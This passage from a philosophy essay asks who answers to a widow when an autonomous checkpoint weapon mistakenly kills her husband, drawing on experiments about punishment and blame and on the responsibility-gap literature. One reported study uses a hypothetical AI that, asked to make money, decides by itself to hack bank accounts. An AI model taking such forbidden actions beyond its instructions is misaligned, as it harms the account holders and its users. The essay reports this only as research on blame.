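The dignity argument must therefore rest on the claim that whoever violates a person's right owes that person an answer, even when reconciliation and safety don't require one. The answer includes the violator's reasons, an acknowledgement of the wrong and whatever repair is possible. A defender of the argument can also endorse retribution but doesn't have to. If a court sent the soldier to prison for twenty years and he never told the widow why he didn't look again, he would still owe her that explanation.

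## Experiments on why people want someone to answer

Much of the argument so far depends on guesses about what people would think. One is that many would side with the widow who still wants an explanation after a counsellor has cured her of all ill will. Psychologists have tested similar guesses by taking away the benefits of a hearing or a punishment and seeing whether people still want it.

### Being heard too late

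In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave undergraduates a task and set a goal for how much work they should do. The experimenter asked some students for their views before setting the goal and others only afterwards, when their views could no longer change it. A third group was never asked. Students who spoke before the goal was set thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. Giving their views also made students feel more in control, which explained part, but not all, of the difference in how fair they thought the procedure was.

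The chance to change a decision, then, isn't the only reason people value a hearing. Lind and Tom Tyler had already proposed that when an authority listens to people, they take it as a sign that they are respected members of the group. That is close to the idea of standing, but nobody had wronged these students, and they were asking for a say, not an explanation. Suppose the army puts a clerk at the automated checkpoint who politely writes down whatever the widow tells him. She might well rate the army as fairer, even though there would still be nobody who answers to her. If a clerk taking notes is enough to satisfy people, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they have received what they are owed.

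### Punishing someone who will never know

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, studied punishment in a three-player game. A punisher and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee returned half of it, a quarter or nothing. The punisher then received another five francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's payment by two francs for every franc spent. In "open" games the trustee received a written message about the punishment. In "hidden" games he never learned of it, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much he would otherwise have received.

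The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23, and each played 54 games against different people. They spent more on punishing trustees who had cheated them, even in the hidden games. Hidden punishment can't teach the trustee anything, so a punisher who cared only about deterrence would have treated fair and unfair trustees alike in those games. The effect on spending was 0.74 in hidden games and 0.99 in open ones, on a standardised scale where 0.5 usually counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The punishers also paid to punish trustees who had cheated the bystander, though less, and in hidden games the effect on spending fell just short of statistical significance. They punished less when a computer had chosen the unfair return, so they weren't just evening out the payments.

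Afterwards the punishers rated their motives on a five-point scale, giving deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution only 1.75. Men who rated deterrence highly did spend more when the trustee would find out, but ratings for retribution were unrelated to how much anyone spent on hidden punishment. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, likewise found that people punish mostly according to what offenders deserve. In their first study, with 336 people, the seriousness of an offence strongly affected the punishment people chose, while the likelihood of detecting such offences, which matters for deterrence, did not. Surveys that ask people why they want wrongdoers punished may therefore overstate how much they care about good effects.

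Crockett and colleagues call their result unambiguous evidence that people will pay for pure retribution. That seems right, but hidden punishment is almost the opposite of accountability. The trustee can't explain himself, object or apologise, because he doesn't know that anything has happened. The experiment is good evidence that people want retribution, but the argument from dignity doesn't depend on that motive.

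The extra money that people spent on open punishment is more relevant, since it bought only the trustee's knowledge that he had been punished. They may have wanted to call him to account, to improve his behaviour or, as Crockett and colleagues point out, to hurt his feelings as well as cost him money.

### What the offender says back

In *Get the Message* (2014), Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer went further and let the offender reply. Victoria McGeer is the philosopher who reads Strawson as a consequentialist. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes one of their three studies. Princeton undergraduates solved anagrams for ten cents each alongside a partner, who was really a computer program. The partner always solved one fewer than the student and then proposed to keep all the money. Most of the students could punish this by cutting the partner's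 earnings.

Some students who punished their partner heard nothing back. Others got a message in which the partner recognised the punishment and admitted to greed but saw nothing wrong with it, explaining that "I always try to get as much as I can". The rest got a message in which the partner admitted to greed and now saw that it was wrong. Only this last message made punishment satisfying. According to Funk, students who got the unrepentant message were no more satisfied than those who heard nothing or those who never had the chance to punish.

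The unrepentant partner did give his reasons. If wronged people wanted only answerability, in the narrow sense of hearing why someone acted as he did, his message should have helped at least a little. Similarly, if the soldier tells the widow that he didn't look again because he never bothers to, he has answered her question truthfully, but she may feel no better than if he had stayed silent. This fits Hieronymi's view that an apology matters because the wrongdoer takes back the claim implied by his act.

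The result also fits a much less flattering explanation. A partner who has seen his mistake is less likely to cheat the next student, so his victim may simply be pleased that the punishment worked. The repentant message both acknowledged the wrong and promised better conduct. To separate the effects of the two, an experimenter would need an offender who sincerely admits the wrong but can never repeat it, like the old soldier dying in the clinic.

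Later experiments separated the offender's change of heart from the punishment. *Not revenge, but change is sweet* (Hechler, Funk and Kessler, 2023) reports three studies, with 824 people in total, in which victims felt more justice had been done when the offender changed, whether or not anyone had punished him. Punishment alone made victims feel more powerful in one study but not in the next. If these results hold for graver wrongs, the widow could get most of what she wants from a soldier who has a change of heart but never goes to prison.

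*Victims need more than power* (Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues, 2022) tested whether victims like a repentant reply because it restores their power over the offender. Hampton's theory would roughly predict this, since she described punishment as the victim's defeat of the wrongdoer. Messages that restored the victim's power made victims more satisfied and readier to reconcile, but Fischer and colleagues report that messages showing moral change had a larger effect. Victims seem to care about rank, as Nussbaum feared, but to care more that the offender understands what he did.

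All these wrongs were small. A student who loses a few cents to a greedy stranger has less reason than a widow to want the wrongdoer to suffer, and perhaps less reason to care about an explanation.

### Blaming the machine, its maker and its user

In an early experiment on algorithms, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) described real bail decisions from Florida to two groups of 200 people. Some of the decisions or recommendations came from a human and others from an AI program. People blamed the human and the program about equally, and were about equally ready to say that each should compensate those it harmed, although a program has no money. They were less inclined to give the program duties or authority in advance, but they expected both the human and the program to justify what they did.

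People may therefore want reasons even from something that can't be sorry. An army could try to meet that wish by having the weapon print an explanation for each shot. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warn that an algorithm that seems to give reasons may look like a fitting target for blame and so draw attention away from the company that built it. They argue this from earlier findings and didn't test it directly, but it suggests that machine explanations could make people less likely to ask who else should answer.

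Other experiments found that people blame machines less than human beings. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about a farm manager who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The manager was an employee, a company or a robot. At least in this story, people judged the act equally wrong in all three cases but blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Their judgement of wrongness depended mainly on whether the manager knew about the pollution.

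Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with people in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first 50 participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. In another version, the user ordered the hacking, and the user's score rose to 87 while the AI's fell to 47.

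Later participants read the story with the roles reversed, so that an AI asked a man to make money and he chose to hack the accounts. People blamed the human more in both roles. The man who hacked the accounts got a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same thing. A human who had only asked for money got 50, compared with 26 for an AI.

Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had released the system without security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants held the developer about as responsible as the AI for causing the loss. They blamed the user less than before, but their view of the AI hardly changed. Carro and Lagnado see this as a sign that people will look past a machine to the people behind it. But this developer had been negligent, whereas the engineers at the automated checkpoint were careful, so the experiment doesn't show whether people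 would demand an answer from someone who had done nothing wrong. The user's scores come closer to showing that, because participants gave him almost half the maximum blame even though his request was innocent.

Whether people are less outraged when an algorithm does harm seems to depend on the kind of harm. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) examined reactions to employers who treated women unfairly in hiring. Across eight studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to hold the employer responsible, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. The opposite seems true of hospital errors. Cambridge Judge Business School reports research in which people assigned more responsibility, and were more likely to sue, when AI was involved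 in a harmful event than when only a human doctor was.

Strawson's remark about the trodden hand may explain the difference. Much of what angers people about discrimination is the contempt behind it, and an algorithm has none. Medical errors usually involve no contempt, so using AI removes little of the offence. Patients may also see the hospital's decision to rely on AI as another reason to complain. If that is right, an automated shooting would anger people less than a contemptuous one, but perhaps not less than a soldier's honest mistake.

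*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on what happens to the blame people direct at a machine. In it, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as the loss of a company's data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who understood both of their cases, 36 per cent gave the AI a share. Whether jurors blamed the AI had little to do with whether they thought AI systems can plan or feel. The experimenters then told the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

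Three jurors first gave the same answer in one case: 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One of them then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and cut the company's to 30. Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 judgements, and in 71 of these the victim or the user ended up with some of the fault that the company could have absorbed. Spreading the AI's share in proportion would increase everyone else's share, which explains part of this. But in 26 of 95 judgements, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional share. American courts reduce a victim's compensation by her share of the fault, so some victims would in effect lose compensation because of what the machine did.

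This is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that people will shift blame from machines to their owners. It doesn't show that people refuse to accept that nobody is at fault, because the shares had to add up to 100, which left the jurors no way to say that nobody was.

### Accuracy against a human decision

If people care enough about having someone answer for a decision, they should accept a less accurate decision to get it. Studies of this trade-off have had mixed results. MIT Sloan (2025) summarises an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. On average, people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a person and the decision didn't need to be tailored to an individual. For personal matters such as medical decisions, they often wanted a human even though the AI performed better.

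In a survey described in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, patients gave more weight to performance than to having a human involved. Many were still uneasy about an AI that decided alone, and they preferred systems that a regulator or hospital had checked. In an experiment on welfare benefits with 800 Americans, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* found that wrongful refusals influenced people's choices between AI programs about four times as strongly as waiting times did. This shows how much people care about accuracy, but the experiment didn't test their attitudes toward human deciders because every option was an AI program.

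None of this measures a wish for accountability. A patient may prefer a doctor because the doctor will notice something unusual about her, as MIT Sloan suggests, or because a doctor is kinder. A proper test would offer people two systems with the same doctor at the bedside and the same error rate, and vary only whether anyone has to explain a mistake to the patient's family. The experimenter could then raise the accountable system's error rate until people switched to the other one. Without such a study, claims that the public would accept more deaths in exchange for accountability are guesses.

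### What people want and what has value

The experiments rule out the claim that people care only about material outcomes. Lind's students judged a procedure by whether anyone had listened to them, even when listening could change nothing. Crockett's participants gave up their own money to punish others and got nothing in return. Funk's students were more satisfied with one message than another, although the money was the same.

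Defenders of the instrumental view can accept all of this, since on Vargas's and Jefferson's theories people can be attached to a useful practice without thinking about its uses. Upbringing could produce such an attachment, and so could evolution. Krasnow et al. (2016) found that when people don't know how someone will treat them, they infer it from how he treats others and punish him accordingly. When they do know, they punish him on that basis instead. The paper concludes that the urge to punish evolved to protect the punisher's own interests. McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, argues that revenge is fundamentally about deterrence, and that once we understand this we can design institutions with "alternative means of scratching the itch". People can still want revenge when there is nobody left to deter, just as they enjoy sweeteners that contain no calories. Crockett and colleagues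 add that in most evolutionary models, punishment works by making cheats worse off, whether or not they know about it. We should then expect people to want to punish cheats even when the cheats will never know.

A wish that persists without bringing benefits may therefore be left over from a time when it brought them. If persistence were enough to prove that what people wish for has value of its own, then punishing generosity in secret would have such value too, which nobody thinks. A few of Crockett's punishers paid to penalise trustees who had generously returned half the money, and they spent as much when the trustee would never know as when he would.

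But an evolved wish, like concern for other people's happiness, can still be a wish for something good. To distinguish the widow's demand from the spite of those few punishers, a defender of premise 2 has to give reasons, such as that the soldier wronged her husband and that she is the soldier's equal. Experiments can show that many people find those reasons compelling, but not that the reasons are good. The finding would still matter, because an intuition that only philosophers shared would be weak support for the premise.

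Because of the same gap, the widow could still be owed an explanation even if the evidence turned out the other way. Wallace's victim is too demoralised to object when people step on his gouty toe, and he would tell a researcher that he expects no apology. If a survey found that farmers near the checkpoint had stopped wanting explanations for the shootings, the army could not conclude that it owed them none.

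## Whether anyone is left to answer when an algorithm decides

If the army owes the farmers explanations, somebody has to provide them. At the first checkpoint, the soldier would do so. According to premise 3, sometimes nobody can fittingly answer for the result when an algorithm decides.

### Machines that learn after leaving the factory

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user by explaining in the operating manual what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no one expects candles to do that.

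Matthias thinks a machine that keeps learning in use fits neither case. One of his examples is a lift that adjusts its own settings to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed since it left the factory. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so the delay isn't a defect. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

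He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He also accepts that ordinary machines sometimes leave nobody responsible. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm with a twenty-minute radio delay, society shares the cost. Learning machines may only add more cases of a kind that people already tolerate.

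### Programmer, commander, machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war, arguing that a war can be just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Killing enemies without meeting this condition, he argues, treats them like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and that person's reasons, which is almost exactly what the widow demands.

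In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft made the decision.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army took on that risk. If the aircraft learns from experience, it may also do things the programmers could neither predict nor prevent. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those things would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

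Armies would rather hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow replies that a shell doesn't choose where to land. If the aircraft really chooses its targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and he would be blamed for a choice he didn't control.

The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that a responsible agent must be one we could punish, and that punishment must involve suffering that could move us to pity. We would also have to feel that punishing the wrong machine did it a serious injustice. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet these conditions. One that did would be a person, and sending it into battle in place of a soldier would only put a different person at risk.

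Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear responsibility. The army can still name an officer and punish him. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill, if no one is held responsible, or to the officer, if he is punished for deaths he could not control.

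The farmer's death is not much like this bombing, because the checkpoint weapon mistook pipe for rockets rather than deciding to kill an innocent man. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can predict it perfectly, it may be similar enough to artillery that the officer who accepted the risk is responsible. So by Sparrow's own reasoning, an officer may be answerable to the widow.

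Sparrow's test for the machine is also stricter than premise 3 requires. Duff's imaginary court, which tells a guilty man to apologise and then lets him go, holds him accountable without making him suffer. A better reason to rule out the weapon as the accountable party is that answering the widow involves accepting that she is entitled to demand an answer, and software that distinguishes pipes from rockets can't accept that.

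### Gaps and accidents

A more exact definition comes from Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. A gap exists only if both of these conditions hold:

- *No responsibility:* an autonomous system does something for which it would be unfair to blame anyone, whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the operator or the system itself.
- *Autonomy:* the system's autonomy is the reason why nobody is responsible.

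Königs then imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle on her own and makes no effort to identify the risks. Once it sets off, she can't control it or predict precisely what it will do, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, and would be even more to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt them.

This leaves people who believe in responsibility gaps with a dilemma. They can say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, which is very hard to believe. Or they can say that gaps arise only when everybody has taken proper care, but then they have to explain what role autonomy plays in creating them. Königs asks them to describe conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine causes the harm but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had caused it.

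The checkpoint story doesn't meet this challenge. Suppose the army had guarded the road with a simple metal detector wired to a gun, and equally careful engineers had missed an equally unforeseeable fault. Nobody would be to blame then either. In both cases, the engineers are excused because they took care.

Oimann's (2023) survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, reports a similar view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. They argue that engineers may reasonably build a bridge that can't withstand a once-a-century storm. If such a storm brings it down, perhaps nobody is responsible for the deaths, but they are an accident and not a new moral problem. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that nobody reasons like this about soldiers. If a soldier from the best-trained battalion yet committed a war crime, the low risk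 of such crimes wouldn't settle whether he was to blame.

So whether the weapon creates a gap depends on what we compare it with. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defines a gap as existing only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. Königs replies that whether the human would have been responsible depends on which human we imagine. The soldier in the first version of the story was careless, but one who had looked twice in bad light and still seen rocket tubes would be no more to blame than the engineers.

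But the careful soldier could still answer. He could tell the widow what he saw and why he didn't wait, and she could press him and perhaps decide his excuse was good. Königs's definition is about blame, but premise 3 is about answering, which a blameless man can also do. At the automated checkpoint, nobody looked at her husband and decided to shoot him, so there is a gap in answering even if Königs is right to doubt that there are gaps in blame.

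### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich himself denies that a lack of control leaves the commander without responsibility, because he thinks the commander has control of a kind. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order he can give such that:

- if he gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if he didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

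By this test the commander doesn't control whether the farmer dies, since on most similar evenings the weapon would have let him pass. But the commander does control whether the weapon's mistakes put people on the road at risk, because they are at risk if he switches it on and not otherwise. Himmelreich argues that control over a risk is enough to help make someone responsible when the risk leads to a death. He sets aside what the commander would need to have known to be responsible.

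A footnote limits the claim to commanders who could have avoided the risk of harm by not deploying the weapon. The commander at the checkpoint may not meet that condition, because the soldiers who would otherwise stand there also shoot people by mistake. He controls only whether the risk to farmers comes from a soldier or from a weapon. He still made that choice, and the widow can ask him to explain it.

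Oimann thinks many people who deny the gap are addressing a different question. Those who believe in the gap mean that no individual user is morally responsible, after the event, for what a weapon did. Pointing to the engineers' duties when they designed the weapon doesn't answer this claim, because a rifle's manufacturer has such duties too, and they don't excuse the person who fires it. Himmelreich avoids this mistake because his commander is a user. But his commander answers for exposing people to a risk, and the widow also wants to know why the shot was fired at her husband.

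Others make more sweeping denials. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our ways of holding agents responsible are flexible enough to include new kinds of machine. Michael Robillard concludes in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the harm these machines cause is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real issue is whether the machines keep risk at a morally acceptable level.

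*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) then proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. In an *epistemic responsibility gap*, it is hard to identify who is to blame. In a *control misalignment*, the wrong people have control, or the right people lack it. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If the army has muddled its records, the widow needs an inquiry, but if the officer on the spot had no way to stop the weapon, the army needs to change who controls it. Neither concept quite covers her original complaint that nobody judged her husband's case. That could be true even if the records were complete and the commander had as much control as anyone could reasonably want.

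### Whether anyone wronged the farmer

All this assumes that there is a wrong to answer for, which the objection to premise 4 put in doubt. The philosopher Linda Eggert traces the problem to what she calls agency without duties. An autonomous weapon can pick out a person and kill him, but it has no duties to breach, because it can't recognise anybody's rights. Eggert considers three ways to explain what happened to a victim like the farmer if no human breached a duty either, and finds fault with each.

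One response to the farmer's death is to call it bad luck, like being struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Eggert thinks this ignores the rights of people like him, and that his death is less like an accident of nature than this suggests. Her objection relies rather heavily on what we would like to be able to say about such victims. But the cases clearly differ, because people built the weapon, pointed it at a road and expected it to kill somebody sooner or later.

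Another response draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. The farmer's family would then have a claim to compensation as victims, which is generally stronger than the claim of people who were merely unlucky. Critics such as Jeff McMahan object that a falling boulder is under no moral constraints and so can't violate a right. Thomson's view is also little help to the widow, because under Premise 1 the answer must come from whoever violated the right, and on this view that is the weapon.

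The last is to program weapons to behave *as though* they had duties. Eggert compares this to John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who produces correct replies in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. A weapon could follow a moral rulebook in the same way. Eggert objects that a moral agent has to recognise moral reasons as such, weigh them against one another, and care about getting the decision right. A simpler objection is that the engineers presumably did design the checkpoint weapon to behave as though farmers had rights. It failed on this evening, and we can't tell from its rulebook who wronged the farmer.

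A person may also breach a duty without being at fault. Suppose an archer carefully checks a field and then shoots a man who was asleep in the long grass. The man had a right not to be killed, so although the archer has an excellent excuse, he still did something that needs excusing. The commander who put the weapon on the road may be in the same position. Philosophers disagree about whether careful people like the archer breach a duty at all, and Eggert worries that some systems act too independently for anyone to trace the harm back to a human breach. That may be true of Sparrow's aircraft. But a weapon that mistakes pipe for rockets while doing the job the army gave it seems more like the archer's arrow than a soldier who disobeys orders. If so, the commander blamelessly violated the farmer's right, and he owes the widow at least an explanation of why he isn't to blame.

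### What could take the place of an answer

If nobody can answer for the shot itself, the army might offer her something else. The table compares the main proposals, again assuming that nobody was careless.

| Substitute | Money | Reasons | Apology | Fitting blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault compensation | Yes | Only if someone also investigates | No | No | No |
| Corporate liability | Yes | For designing and selling the weapon | From the company | Only if the company did wrong | Fines, if it did wrong |
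| Accepting responsibility in advance | If the terms include it | For deploying the weapon | For the death, without admitting fault | No | Possible but unfair |
| Punishing the machine | No | A record of what it detected | Words at most | Disputed | Disputed |
| Legal personality for the machine | Up to the value of its assets | A record of what it detected | Words at most | No | Seizure or shutdown |

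No-fault compensation is the easiest to arrange. The state or the manufacturer pays for every mistaken death without asking who was careless, much as Matthias's society shares the cost of the Mars vehicle. Oimann objects that payment can't satisfy the victims' resentment. She draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who argues that people want to punish someone for serious harm and that robots will leave them without a suitable culprit. This objection is weak if there is no culprit, because the widow isn't owed someone to punish. The widow has a better complaint, which she also had against the insurer, that a cheque comes with no explanation. The law could meet part of this complaint by requiring an investigation before each payment, with the findings sent to her.

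Besides paying the widow, a company can have its board explain why it released the weapon, and its representatives can listen to her and apologise on its behalf. Oimann notes that a group can sometimes be responsible even when it would be unfair to blame any of its members, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda argues that the supposed AI responsibility gap is really this problem or the related one of collective agency. But Himmelreich lists group agents alongside autonomous weapons as things that can act but perhaps can't be responsible, so blaming the company might only move the gap from the weapon to the company. Still, the company consists of people whom the widow can question.

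Power may matter here as much as philosophy. Matthias said in The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that the designers, developers and users of an autonomous weapon acknowledge in advance that it may act unpredictably, and agree to be morally responsible if it does. They call this a moral gambit and would support it with audits and a procedure for finding and redressing mistakes. They limit the proposal to non-lethal uses, so it would not cover the checkpoint.

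Agreeing to take the blame doesn't make anyone blameworthy. An innocent man who volunteers to be the scapegoat is still innocent. But people can take on a duty to explain and to make amends, as a mother does when she apologises to a neighbour for the window her son has broken. A commander could promise to meet the family of anyone his weapon killed by mistake, tell them why he had trusted it, and say that he was sorry.

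The philosopher Bartek Chomanski doubts that armies would keep such promises. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake, but that December it announced that nobody would be punished. Chomanski also fears the opposite, that officers who expected blame would refuse to use a weapon even when it would save lives. He compares them to a supervisor at the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s, whose reviewers were ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average drug took more than two and a half years. The supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because approving it so quickly would look bad if anything went wrong.

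These objections apply to armies and agencies as they now operate, and better rules might answer them. When nobody seems responsible, Gong (2025) would assign responsibility rather than rely on volunteers. It would fall mainly on people who deliberately took the step that put the situation beyond control and expected to benefit personally from it. This rule fits a firm that sells the weapon for profit better than an officer who gains nothing by switching it on. It is also a better reason for making someone pay compensation than for blaming them.

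The Gradient's essay defends punishing the machine itself. It imagines future military robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong, represents how serious it was, and changes how the robot will act. The essay argues that blame works partly by getting wrongdoers to see their mistake and change, so a robot that responded to blame in this way could deserve it. It acknowledges that disabling a robot that can't suffer may not strictly be punishment, and that engineers could design the robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it about the error, which would make punishment unnecessary.

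That last admission shows how little the proposal would do for the widow. Tigard, whom Oimann quotes, likewise suggests restricting what a machine may do and rewriting its faulty code. Such measures may well prevent another death. But rewriting code is an extreme case of what Strawson called managing or training someone, and the widow wasn't asking the army to fix the weapon. A language model could write her a moving apology on the weapon's behalf, but it wouldn't come from anyone unless something in the machine accepted that she was entitled to it.

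One reason to make a machine a legal person is that when it does harm, there may be no human being to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers software agents that earn enough to pay for their own servers and may keep running after their owners die. Shipping law faced a similar problem because shipowners were often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so it lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. The paper suggests that courts could seize an AI agent's funds or shut down its software in the same way. It also mentions the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could let a slave trade with, which capped what the owner had to pay for the slave's dealings.

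For an agent with no owner, this may be the only way to get any money. But the checkpoint weapon has an owner, and the *peculium* shows the risk of treating the weapon as a separate person with its own small fund. The army could pay the widow what was in the fund and refuse to pay the rest, on the grounds that only the weapon was liable.

### The moral crumple zone

An army that wants to avoid this criticism can put a human back into the process. When Sparrow contacted the manager of an American programme to automate ground combat, the manager was quick to insist that a person would approve every use of lethal force. Sparrow expected that arrangement to end as battles became too fast for human decisions. He also pointed out that approving a target means little if the person relies on a computer to identify it. For example, a fighter pilot who sees only an icon marked hostile can't tell whether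 the label is correct.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots used to relying on automation suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, but the design also contributed by handing them control when they were least prepared to use it.

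Suppose the army puts a corporal in front of a screen at the checkpoint. The weapon flags the farmer's truck as carrying rockets, and the corporal has four seconds to press a button. He has no scope, and his superiors reprimand anyone who rejects too many targets. After the shooting, the widow gets the corporal's name, an apology and perhaps a court martial, which is more than any of the substitutes in the table would give her. But if she asks the corporal why he didn't look again, he can truthfully say that the army had set up his job so that he couldn't.

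This wrongs the corporal and deceives the widow about who decided. The people who set the time limit and punished hesitation could answer her question, but she may never think to ask them.

### Losses that better rules could repair

The army could give the widow much of what she lacks. It can keep records and show them to her, name the officer who deployed the weapon, and require him to meet her. A legislature can require every such weapon to have a registered owner who must pay for its mistakes. If she gets none of this, the cause is somebody's policy, not the nature of algorithms. Accountability can also be missing when humans decide, as they did in the Kabul strike, for which the families saw nobody held to account.

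Having nobody to blame isn't always a loss either. If everyone involved took proper care, a rule that blamed someone anyway would only add an injustice to her husband's death.

No rule can give her afterwards the reasoning of the person who judged that her husband was a threat, because there was no such person. The log can show that the weapon classified the pipe as rockets, and the commander can explain why he trusted it to do so, but nobody can tell her what they saw in the truck that evening or admit that they should have waited. Somebody can usually answer for the decision to delegate, provided that institutions make him do it. The part of premise 3 that survives is that nobody can answer for the judgement about the farmer. The army could prevent this only by having an officer judge each target before the shot, with enough time to look twice.

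## Fewer deaths against the possibility of holding someone accountable

An officer who has to judge each target may kill more farmers than the weapon would on its own, because he gets tired and frightened and may see less at dusk than its sensors do. The soldier's checkpoint and the automated one killed the same number of people, so it was easy to prefer the one where somebody could be held accountable. According to Premise 4, losing that accountability is a reason against delegation. Premise 5 adds that this reason is strong enough to limit delegation, which is much harder to believe if the limit leads to more deaths.

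### What respect for an enemy requires

Sparrow argues that a war is just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he bases this condition on respect for the enemy. He accepts that in a confused battle there may be deaths for which nobody could justly be held responsible, and he calls these regrettable failures to meet the standard. He rules out only weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason, since nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. But mines also kill many civilians, often long after a war has ended, so it is hard to tell how much of our objection to them concerns responsibility.

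Königs argues that even if responsibility gaps exist, we needn't worry much about them. On his account of gaps, a careless engineer still faces blame, claims for damages and punishment, so engineers still have reason to take care. That seems right, provided courts can tell careful engineers from careless ones.

He then turns to Sparrow. The usual rules of war require armies to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military gain, and to use the least harmful means. A weapon can satisfy all three even if nobody is responsible for what it does. Sparrow therefore needs a fourth rule, and Königs thinks respect is too weak to support one. If we had to choose between sending a message of respect and saving a single life, he says, we should obviously save the life. Commanders could also show respect in other ways, such as observing a minute's silence for the weapon's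 victims. Better still, they could do everything possible to avoid killing civilians, which might mean using the weapon.

Königs adds that if leaving nobody responsible is disrespectful, it is so only by convention, which people can change. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect the convention to change by itself. Shoppers got used to self-checkout tills, and few people now think that artillery shows an enemy less respect than face-to-face combat.

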